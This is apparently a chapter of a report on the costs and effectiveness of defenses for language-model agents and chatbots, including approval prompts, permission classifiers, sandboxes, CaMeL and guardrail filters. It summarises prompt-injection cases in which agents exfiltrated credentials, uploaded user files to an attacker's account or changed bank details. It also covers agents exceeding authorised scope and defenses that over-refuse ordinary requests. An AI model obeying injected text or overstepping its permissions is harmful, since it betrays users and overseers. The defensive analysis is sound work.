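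But only 38 of those 15,000 files would contain attacks, and reviewers who see almost 400 harmless files for every attack may stop looking carefully, as Axelsson feared. If they missed more than about 7% of the attacks, the saving would disappear. Review can also be too expensive. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) considers review costs of 40% to 90% of the cost of an error. At those prices, review saves money only when the first check is quite likely to be wrong.

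### False refusals in a test of eleven defenses

Without a defense, the six small models that Zhang and colleagues tested accepted 7.5–31.5% of unsafe requests. Self-Defend, which checks each request first, lowered this to 0–8.5% but raised the share of ordinary requests refused outright from 1.6–2.8% to 4–68%. SmoothLLM reduced unsafe acceptance by at most four percentage points and produced about six times as many output tokens.

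| Model and defense | Unsafe requests accepted | Ordinary requests fully refused | Accuracy on school math | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, no defense | 7.5% | 1.6% | 81% | 504 |
| Llama 3.1, Self-Defend | 1.5% | 4.4% | 81% | 532 |
| Llama 3.1, SmoothLLM | 7.0% | 1.6% | 55% | 3,016 |
| Mistral, no defense | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% | 436 |
| Mistral, Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% | 468 |
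| Mistral, SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 44% | 2,627 |

The models are old, and nobody revised the unsafe requests after a refusal, so we can't use the percentages to predict how a current model would perform against adaptive attackers.

The results do show how much the cost of false refusals can change a ranking. Suppose again that 1 in 10,000 requests is unsafe and a false refusal costs $4. On Mistral, Self-Defend would prevent 27 harmful answers per million requests but add about $2.6 million in false refusal costs, so it would pay for itself only if each harmful answer cost more than about $97,000. On Phi-3.5, where it caused far fewer extra refusals, the break-even cost is about $5,300 per harmful answer.

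Zhang and colleagues recommend PPL, a filter that looks for improbable text, as a default for general-purpose assistants because it preserves accuracy and adds little computation. But in their tests, models with PPL fully refused 43% to 45% of ordinary requests, and unsafe acceptance fell by at most 3.5 points. At $4 per false refusal, PPL would cost more than $1.6 million per million requests, so its low running cost would hardly matter.

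## Counting approval prompts and other demands on users

Responding to approval prompts, reading warnings, setting permissions and following security rules take up users' time and attention. No vendor bills for this, so it is easy to leave out of a comparison.

### Why people skip security tasks

Security staff often put ignored advice down to laziness. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring it is often rational, because everyone pays for the advice in effort while only the few who would have become victims benefit. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average user loses six minutes a year, so even advice that prevented every attack would have to take less than about one second a day. Herley's rule is that advice does more harm than good unless:

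cost of the effort < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Advice on spotting fake bank websites takes users far more time than it saves. Herley estimated that users lose an average of 2.2 minutes a year to such sites, assuming that 0.37% of users fall victim each year and lose 10 hours each. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long.

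This comparison counts only users' time, since banks usually refunded the stolen money. In a workplace, the employer bears most of the loss from a leak, while employees make most of the effort to prevent one. A security task can therefore be worthwhile for the company but not for the employee who has to do it.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits to themselves as well as to the company. The "compliance budget" is the limited effort that people will give to security, and compliance declines beyond that limit. Slides titled *Designing for the Human Element in Security* add that perceived effort accumulates across tasks and matters more than the effort a researcher could measure.

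Seventeen interviews can't show how many prompts a day exhaust the budget. But if the budget exists, each new prompt leaves people with less attention for the existing ones, and the mistakes they make on those as a result count against the new prompt.

### People and an automated check on the same commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to require users' approval by default before running commands or changing files. Its "auto mode" replaces most of these prompts with a classifier that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of the two approaches.

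A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%).

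Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The marginal value of each defense comes from the commands it alone blocked. Adding the check to human review stops 800 more commands, which raises the share blocked by 76 percentage points. Adding human review to the check stops 6 more, which raises it by 0.6 points. Testers would have caught about 16 of the check's 116 misses if they had caught them at their overall rate.

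The 0.6 points apply to a system in which either the check or the user can veto a command. Many systems instead let the user overrule the check. If the testers had made the final decision on every command that the check blocked, and had behaved as they did in the study, they would have let 800 of the 937 through. A warning from the check would probably make some of them more careful, but how much more is uncertain.

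The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many harmless prompts stop reading them. Some of the decline may have another cause, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and may have been careless from the start.

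### What users do with prompts at work

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were safe. Users' settings are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and by June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allows any shell command or has nearly the same effect.

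Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

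Asking users to set rules in advance may save their attention. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task.

| Design | Prompts per person | Total time | Out-of-task actions blocked |
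|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Model passes doubtful actions to the user | 10 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| User sets "allow", "ask" or "never" rules first | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The rules cut prompts by about 40%, but writing them took time, and the 13-second saving could have been due to chance. The rules also gave the least protection, because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions they saw. The model in the middle row passed all seven of those actions to the user, and people still approved 46% of them.

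Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. The task didn't ask for this call, but many travelers would welcome it. An operator should count only the approvals it would regret.

### What the automated check misses

The 89% figure comes from a company testing its own product. The commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, and the testers had none of their own code at risk. Careful developers working on their own systems might well do better than 13.6%, and the check might do worse on commands that are harmful only in context.

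An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives results from March 2026 on more realistic cases. The check uses a fast filter that errs toward blocking, then a slower one that rechecks only what the fast filter flagged.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
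| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Sample size | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the slower stage prevents about 809 false blocks in 10,000 actions and lets through about one more dangerous action. It is worth having if a miss does less than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. A false block usually leads only to a retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. But Claude Code returns to manual approval after 20 blocks in a session. With the fast filter alone, a user would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 with both stages. A strict check could therefore bring back the approval prompts it was meant to replace.

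The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a request to clean up a set of code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite their history.

Independent tests have concentrated on this weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later used the same kind of task on three products. Of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24, Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35, and OpenAI Codex's approved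 78 of 84. These rates come from vague requests, such as deleting old files without mentioning whose, and would be much too high as estimates for ordinary traffic.

Vague requests are also where a person could add more than 0.6 points to the check. In 132 of the 143 cases, the rule that the agent broke appeared in neither the request nor the information the tools returned, so only the user could have known it. Approving actions one by one is a slow way to supply that knowledge. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence naming the permitted owner, component and environment, the checks' miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks blocked fewer legitimate actions. In 384 fresh runs with the sentence included, the agents never tried to exceed their permission. The researchers derived their sentences from the benchmark's answers, and users will rarely write one as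 exact. But a sentence that takes 30 seconds to write takes less time than reading two approval prompts carefully.

How much the check adds against prompt injection depends heavily on the model behind it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, ran 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. With permission checks turned off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode could add at most 0.09 percentage points of protection in that test. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded without checks and 5.8% succeeded in the comparable Codex mode, a reduction of about 13 percentage points. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model.

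Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the work they were doing. A language model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

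Despite these gaps, by November 2026 Claude Code started interactive sessions on every plan in auto mode, which uses automatic checking, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### Pricing prompts in minutes and workarounds

Herley's rule extends to a single approval prompt. The prompt is worth showing when:

p × c × M > t × w + (1 − p) × r × F

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, c is the share of harmful actions that the person would stop and no other defense would, and M is the loss from a harmful action. The prompt takes time t, and w is the value of that time. In the last term, r is the share of harmless actions that the person wrongly denies, and F is the cost of each denial.

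In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the median time spent on a plain prompt was 16.3 seconds. A developer who spent that long on each of 50 prompts a day would spend almost 14 minutes a day on them, or about 57 hours over 250 working days. At $60 an hour, that would cost about $3,400, or $0.27 per prompt.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 concerns a dangerous command and wrong denials cost nothing. If human review is the only defense and stops 13.6% of these commands, it pays for itself if the average dangerous command would cause more than about $20,000 in losses. With the automated check already in place, review raises the share stopped by only 0.6 percentage points, and the break-even loss rises to about $477,000. Even if people click through in three seconds, that figure would still be about $88,000. The operator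 should measure time and catch rate on the same people, because a three-second glance won't catch as much as a careful reading.

Automatic review removes most approval prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, a sealed environment, and has a reviewing agent check only the actions that would leave it. OpenAI reports that sessions then stop for human approval about 200 times less often. At that rate, the developer with 50 prompts a day would see one every four days.

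Workarounds lower the benefit of prompts as well as their cost. If users bypass the prompts in a quarter of sessions, a 13.6% catch rate falls to 10.2%. It falls to about 8% if those sessions also run twice as many commands as the others, which is plausible because people bypass prompts to let long tasks run.

Adding approval prompts can reduce security. Suppose a company requires approval only for changes to its live systems. Staff catch half of the harmful changes they review, and 5% of sessions bypass the prompts, so review stops 47.5% of harmful changes. The company then adds prompts for routine commands, and the share of sessions that bypass prompts rises to 25%. Review now stops only 37.5% of harmful changes to live systems, even if the remaining staff read as carefully as before. To make up for this, the routine prompts would have to prevent enough small losses to offset the larger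 losses from the additional harmful changes that get through. An operator can watch for this problem by recording how many sessions run with prompts off, and how many broad allow-rules people write, before and after adding a prompt.

### Where human review still pays

People pay more attention to some decisions than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% shows that people read plans and are willing to reject them, but it isn't a detection rate, because many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety. A plan also appears once per task and describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can judge.

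Better explanations improve decisions about individual actions too. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt. Many of the unsafe requests were for actions that looked harmless without their history, such as sending an approved auditor a file containing data the user had said not to share.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
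|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the information around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

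Replacing the plainest prompt with the best one stops another 31% of unsafe requests. Users take 17 seconds longer to respond, which costs $0.14 at $30 an hour, and they wrongly deny nearly 6 more of every 100 harmless requests. If each wrong denial costs $10, the better prompt is worthwhile when the expected loss per request, p × M, exceeds about $2.35. That includes an action with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss, but not one with the same chance of causing a $120 loss.

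These catch rates almost certainly overstate what people would catch in real work. With a plain prompt, people blocked 45% of unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe. In Yan's study, where seven in 18 actions went beyond the task, they blocked 60%. They blocked only 13.6% when a single dangerous command appeared among many routine ones. The studies differ in other ways, but people probably catch a smaller share of unsafe requests when such requests are rarer.

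Even a much lower catch rate can justify reviewing rare actions when mistakes are expensive. Suppose the online retailer's staff use an agent that sends 500 customer files a year to outside partners, one in 10,000 goes to the wrong place, and a leak costs $1.36 million on average. The expected loss is $68,000 a year. If well-explained prompts stop only 20% of these mistakes, they save $13,600 a year. Reading 500 prompts at 33 seconds each takes under five hours, or about $140, and 71 wrong denials at $10 each add $710.

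Anthropic likewise says that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs several automatic sessions at once but goes back to approving each step when the agent comments on colleagues' code. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. Interrupting takes no time while the work goes well, but it can come too late to stop an irreversible action, so an operator should keep the approval prompt for those actions.

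## Counting engineering and operating labor

The retailer's refund guardrail would prevent about $10,800 of fraud a year, enough to pay for about 121 hours of a security analyst's time. Staff could easily spend more time than that installing the guardrail, testing it and reading what it flags, so labor can make a defense unprofitable even when its fee is tiny.

### What an hour of work costs

The median US information security analyst earned $62.11 an hour in May 2025, or $129,180 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*. Software developers earned slightly more, $134,040 a year. Employers also pay for benefits, and wages make up only 69.9% of what private employers spend on labor, according to the bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). An hour of an analyst's work therefore costs about $89 ($62.11 / 0.699). This estimate uses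 the average wage share for all private jobs and leaves out equipment and management.

### One-time, yearly and per-flag work

The table gives invented hours for a filter that checks a million requests a year.

| Work | How often | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the filter to the application | Once | 120 |
| Writing the policy on what to block | Once | 40 |
| Building a test set and choosing the threshold | Once | 80 |
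| First red-team test | Once | 60 |
| Retesting after model updates and new attacks | Every year | 80 |
| Updating the policy, test set and threshold | Every year | 60 |
| Responding to incidents | Every year | 30 |
| Reviewing a flag and handling any appeal | For each flag | 0.1 |

The last row assumes five minutes per review, plus a 20-minute appeal for one flag in 20. At $89 an hour, each flag costs $8.90. A two-minute review by support staff at $30 an hour would cost only $1, so it matters who does the reviewing.

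The yearly labor cost is:

C = w × (H/T + Y + F × h)

Here w is the hourly cost, H the one-time hours, T the years the defense stays in service, Y the yearly hours, F the number of flags a year and h the hours per flag. Suppose the filter catches 95 of 100 attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it raises about 1,095 flags. Over a three-year life, labor costs 89 × (100 + 170 + 109.5), or about $33,800 a year, compared with a fee of $750 for one Bedrock policy on the same traffic.

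If the operator replaces the filter after one year, the yearly labor cost rises to about $51,600. The operator should therefore be cautious about assuming a long service life, especially for a filter fitted closely to one model.

A ready-made defense still needs some of this work. The automated check in Claude Code comes with more than twenty rules on what to block, but it treats a customer's own code repositories, storage and internal services as external unless the customer lists them as trusted. Test sets also take longer to build than their size suggests. Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test on because Claude had to attempt each one in a real session and someone had to notice and label it.

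### Red-teaming and bug bounties

At $89 an hour, the UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute jailbreak would cost about $15 in labor and its 7-hour jailbreak about $620, although the institute's experts probably earn more than the median analyst. The 60 hours in the table would cost $5,340.

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find a flaw. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a model protected by its Constitutional Classifiers. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours, and four of them shared $55,000, or about $15 per hour of testing. Paying staff $89 an hour for the same time would have cost about $330,000. Few operators could get testing at this price, since many people probably took part for the challenge of beating a well-known AI company.

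The advertised prize can also be a poor guide to the cost. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its model to answer ten biology and chemistry safety questions. If an operator offered the same prize and estimated a 30% chance of paying it, the expected payment would be $7,500. Spending half an hour checking each of 200 entries would cost another $8,900 in labor.

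There appear to be few good public figures on how many hours language model operators spend on flag review, appeals, incident response and policy upkeep. An operator can measure the hours for flag review and appeals by timing its own staff during a two-week trial.

### When a free filter costs the most

Suppose a free open-source filter also catches 95 of the 100 attacks but has a false-positive rate of 1%. It produces about 10,094 flags a year, and reviewing them takes about 1,009 hours and costs $89,800. The paid filter costs far less, at about $9,700 to review its 1,095 flags plus the $750 fee. It would remain cheaper at any fee below about $80 per 1,000 requests, which is more than 100 times the Bedrock price.

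The operator could review a random 5% of the free filter's flags for about $4,500. The filter's decisions would then stand for the other 95%, and the operator would have to pay for the false refusals among them.

### Building or buying

An operator that builds its own guardrail saves on fees but spends more on labor. Building becomes cheaper when:

requests a year > extra yearly labor cost / saving per request

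Suppose building a defense instead of buying one adds $60,000 a year in labor, about 13 hours a week at $89 an hour, and saves $0.50 per 1,000 requests. The operator would need 120 million requests a year, or almost four per second, to break even. At a million requests a year, the operator would save only $500 to offset the added labor. If the vendor then cut its price and the saving fell to $0.10 per 1,000 requests, the break-even volume would rise to 600 million requests a year.

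Better accuracy is usually a stronger reason to build. A guardrail fitted to the operator's own traffic would prevent one false refusal per 1,000 requests if its false-positive rate were 0.1 percentage points lower. If each false refusal costs $4, the total saving would rise to $4.50 per 1,000 requests and the break-even volume would fall to about 13 million requests. The operator should test a small prototype for this advantage before committing to the full build.

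### Least privilege

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* separates yearly spending on measures such as monitoring, which makes a breach less likely, from the lasting design of access controls, which limits the damage if one occurs. Designing these controls takes labor at the start and again whenever the agent gets a new tool, but usually creates few flags to review.

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions it needs. If the retailer's agent can open only the current customer's record, a hidden instruction can't make it export the whole database.

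*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) tested agents running on seL4, a small operating system kernel, which refused any call to a function that the task didn't require. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in the data an agent reads while it pays bills or summarizes messages. Successful attacks fell from 48% to 7%. Without attacks, the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 68% to 58%. That drop could be due to chance, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily miss a real loss.

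If the drop in completed tasks is real, it could cost more than the design work. Suppose each failed task costs $4 and one task in 10,000 contains an attack. Losing ten tasks in 100 costs an average of $0.40 per task, so least privilege saves money only if a successful attack costs more than about $9,800.

These results come from one older model, GPT-4o mini, and from nearly ideal permissions, which Alhindi took from the benchmark's own solutions. A real operator must set permissions before knowing what users will ask. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent often has no developer to write an access policy for each task, only a user who may know nothing about security.

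Permissions that look safe for each agent can also be unsafe for a team of agents. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay invoices and let only one of them read email. That agent passed on text from a malicious email, and in 7 of 40 runs the coordinating agent changed a supplier's bank details. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and the attack failed in all 40 runs. This fix requires some programming but no reviewers. It works only when the team needs just a few fixed fields from each message.

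### Spending caps

Every attack that still succeeded in Alhindi's benchmark test used functions that the task needed. About half of these attacks sent money to the attacker through the function the agent needed to pay a bill. A spending cap limits this kind of loss.

If a cap limited each of the 300 successful fraudsters to $50, the retailer's yearly loss would fall from $36,000 to $15,000 or less. The cap takes little programming, but staff must handle legitimate refunds above $50. At 3,000 of these refunds a year, five minutes each and $30 an hour, that labor would cost $7,500. The cap would still save at least $13,500 a year if staff reject the larger fraudulent claims and fraudsters don't split them into smaller ones. A monthly limit per customer makes splitting harder.

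### Sandboxes

A sandbox must restrict both file and network access, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could send out secret keys over an open network, or use open file access to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

Sandboxes can stop attacks that other defenses miss. In an internal test described by Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts with that prompt. Defenses that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Blocking unapproved network destinations or access to the credentials file would have prevented the theft.

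A sandbox can also save labor. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. For a developer who would otherwise spend about $3,400 of time a year on prompts, that saves roughly $2,850. Sandbox work that costs $60,000 a year would then break even at about 21 developers. If developers spend only three seconds on each prompt, it would break even at about 114.

Maintaining a sandbox can take considerable labor, because staff must configure it for each new capability. Anthropic devoted more engineering effort to containment than to supervising what its agents do, and still had failures. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. A malicious file contained the key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent used it to upload the user's files there. The failure was in Anthropic's custom network filter, not in the widely used isolation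 software around it. An operator should therefore spend most of its testing time on the parts it writes itself.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, prevents untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program of steps.
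2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values that the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks those values and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message. An attacker who posts in the channel might get the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but can't add a step that deletes files. A policy against using addresses from the channel would stop the misdirected message but also block the user's request, so someone has to decide which risk to accept for each tool.

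Tallam and Miller (2025) warn in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL's security policies become duplicated and inconsistent in organizations with hundreds of tools. If 200 tools each needed four hours of policy work, the first version would cost about $71,000. Staff must also document the format of each tool's output, because the planning model writes its program before it receives any output.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents using five commercial models. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but the benefit depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so CaMeL added no measured security there, though stronger attacks might still show a benefit. In the attacks that succeeded despite CaMeL, one agent had passed untrusted text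 to another as an instruction. Sending such text through a separate data channel stopped all of these attacks.

Smaller models work poorly with CaMeL. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 open models and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of episodes. The paper's alternative, also called CapLite, derives its rules automatically from the tools' descriptions and lets an agent send or change something only if the user's request names the recipient, amount or object.

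| Defense and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, one older model (Alhindi) | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% |
| CaMeL, five commercial models (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% → 0.2% | Down 21.6 points, on a different benchmark |
| CaMeL, 15 open models (Xu and colleagues) | 16.7% → 0.1% | 59% → 25% |
| CapLite, 15 open models (Xu and colleagues) | 16.7% → 0% | 59% → 28% |

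CaMeL reduced task completion by a smaller amount, 13.4 points, for the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system completed 59 but let slightly more attacks through.

Failed tasks can easily cost more than the labor. At the same $4 per failed task and one attack per 10,000 tasks, CaMeL on the 15 open models would save money only if each successful attack cost more than about $83,500. It also used more than three times as many tokens as an undefended agent, whereas CapLite used about 40% fewer.

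Agents that operate a computer through its screen are even harder to protect this way, because the planning model doesn't have access to what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that its design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models and took as much engineering effort as building earlier computer-use agents. For a single deployment, buying such a design is probably better than building it.

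### Charging shared work to several defenses

Several defenses often use the same test set, logs and review team. Dividing that cost equally among them can lead to bad decisions. Suppose shared work costs $30,000 a year and supports three filters that prevent different losses. After their own costs, the filters save $15,000, $12,000 and $8,000 a year, so the whole program gains $5,000. If each filter is charged $10,000 for the shared work, the third appears to lose $2,000. But if the shared cost stays the same without it, removing that filter would leave the program losing $3,000 a year.

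Splitting the $30,000 shared cost equally assigns $10,000 to each of the three filters, so the filter worth $8,000 appears to lose money. If the operator drops it, the share for each of the other two rises to $15,000, and the filter worth $12,000 now appears to lose money. If the operator drops that one too, the full $30,000 falls on the last filter, and the operator abandons a program that was worth having.

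The operator should charge each filter only for the work that would disappear without it, such as reviewing its flags, and then check that the filters' combined savings cover the shared cost. If the test set and review team already exist for other reasons, the operator should charge a new filter only for the extra test cases and hours it needs.

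## Ranking alternative defenses by cost and effect

An operator that knows the full cost of each defense still has to choose between products that do the same job. Suppose it wants one filter for incoming prompts and has a dozen candidates. The cheapest probably won't catch the most attacks, so the operator has to decide how much to pay for each additional attack caught. Health economists make the same kind of choice when they compare screening tests or vaccination programs, and their method works for filters with little change.

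### The procedure

1. Express the cost and effect of every option in the same unit, such as per 1,000 requests. Include the option of having no filter.
2. Drop every dominated option, meaning one that another option equals or beats on every measure and beats on at least one.
3. Put the remaining options in order of cost, cheapest first.
4. Divide the extra cost of each option over the next cheaper one by its extra effect. The result is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio.
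5. Drop any option whose ratio exceeds that of the next costlier option, and recalculate. Health economists call this extended dominance.
6. Choose the costliest remaining option whose ratio is below the value of one more catch.

For a cheaper option A and a costlier option B, the ratio is:

ICER = (cost of B − cost of A) / (effect of B − effect of A)

Choosing a filter is much like choosing a medical test. *Cost-effectiveness of different strategies for diagnosis of uncomplicated urinary tract infections* ranks tests by the cost of each additional woman they classify correctly. For the final step, *Cost-effectiveness simulation and analysis of colorectal cancer screening in Hong Kong* limits the acceptable cost to $50,000 per life-year gained. An operator's limit is the loss it avoids by stopping one more harmful request.

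An evaluator can drop dominated options without putting a dollar value on false refusals or delay. If one filter is slower, more expensive and less accurate than another, it is the wrong choice whatever those values are. But this step can't remove every bad option. No product can dominate having no filter, because that costs nothing, adds no delay and blocks no harmless prompts.

### What BELLS-O tested

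*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) provides the measurements this procedure requires. The researchers, none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, tested 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false positives, delay and cost. Some of the systems are specialized filters, and others are general language models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers instructed to answer 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one.

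The tests covered three tasks. For content moderation (spotting harmful requests or answers), the input test used 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, plus 300 harmless prompts. For jailbreak detection, the team disguised requests with 13 techniques, including role-play, encoding and translation into rare languages, and added three other collections of attacks. For prompt injection, it used two public datasets.

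No type of system was best at everything. In content moderation, the best specialized filters detected about as much as the best general models, and specialized filters typically answered about five times faster. General models were better at distinguishing jailbreaks from harmless requests disguised in similar ways. Two dedicated detectors performed best on prompt injection.

Many options can be ruled out immediately because another performs as well or better at lower cost. On incoming prompts, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four measures, at about a sixth of the cost. *StepShield* (2026), a test of guards that watch AI agents for rogue behavior, likewise found that one guard, ConstraintGuard, was outperformed on every metric. *SafePyramid* (2026), which tested how well models enforce written policies, found large cost differences between models with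 similar scores.

### Three filters for a million prompts

In paired tests by Waibl and colleagues, three systems were in the top group for incoming prompts: ministral-3b, a small general model from Mistral; gpt-oss-120b; and Qwen3Guard-8B, a specialized filter from Alibaba. Suppose an operator receives a million prompts, 10,000 of them harmful. The costs cover only compute, with each system checking one prompt at a time.

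| Filter | Compute cost | Harmful prompts caught | Extra cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ministral-3b | $29 | 9,290 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | $64 | 9,350 | $35 / 60 = $0.58 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | $129 | 9,490 | $65 / 140 = $0.46 |

No filter here dominates another on cost and detection, but step 5 eliminates gpt-oss-120b. That filter is a better buy than ministral-3b only if a catch is worth more than $0.58, but Qwen3Guard is a better buy than gpt-oss-120b at any value above $0.46, so gpt-oss-120b is never the best of the three. The operator then compares the remaining two. Qwen3Guard costs $100 more than ministral-3b and catches 200 more harmful prompts, or $0.50 for each additional one.

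*Cost-effectiveness of early detection of breast cancer in Catalonia (Spain)* explains extended dominance in terms of mixing two other options. If the operator sent 30% of prompts to Qwen3Guard and the rest to ministral-3b, it would catch 9,350, the same number as gpt-oss-120b, for $59 instead of $64. This comparison shows why gpt-oss-120b, the middle option, is poor value, but running a filter this way would be risky because an attacker could resend a prompt until the weaker system handled it.

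The ratios depend heavily on how common harmful prompts are. If only 1 in 10,000 were harmful, the same compute would catch a hundredth as many, and the ratios would rise to $58 and $46. The middle option would still drop out, but the operator would have to value each catch much more to justify Qwen3Guard.

### Why average cost per catch misleads

Choosing the filter with the lowest average cost per harmful prompt caught is simpler, but it favors cheap, weak filters. OpenAI's moderation service is free and caught 74.1% of harmful prompts in BELLS-O. At that rate, it would catch 7,410 of the 10,000 in this example. Its average cost per catch is zero, so it would rank first even if it caught only ten.

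Moving from the free service to ministral-3b costs $29 and catches another 1,880 harmful prompts, at about 1.5 cents each. If each catch saves the operator $6, the free service saves $44,460 and Qwen3Guard saves $56,811 after its compute cost, even though Qwen3Guard has the highest average cost per catch of the four defenses.

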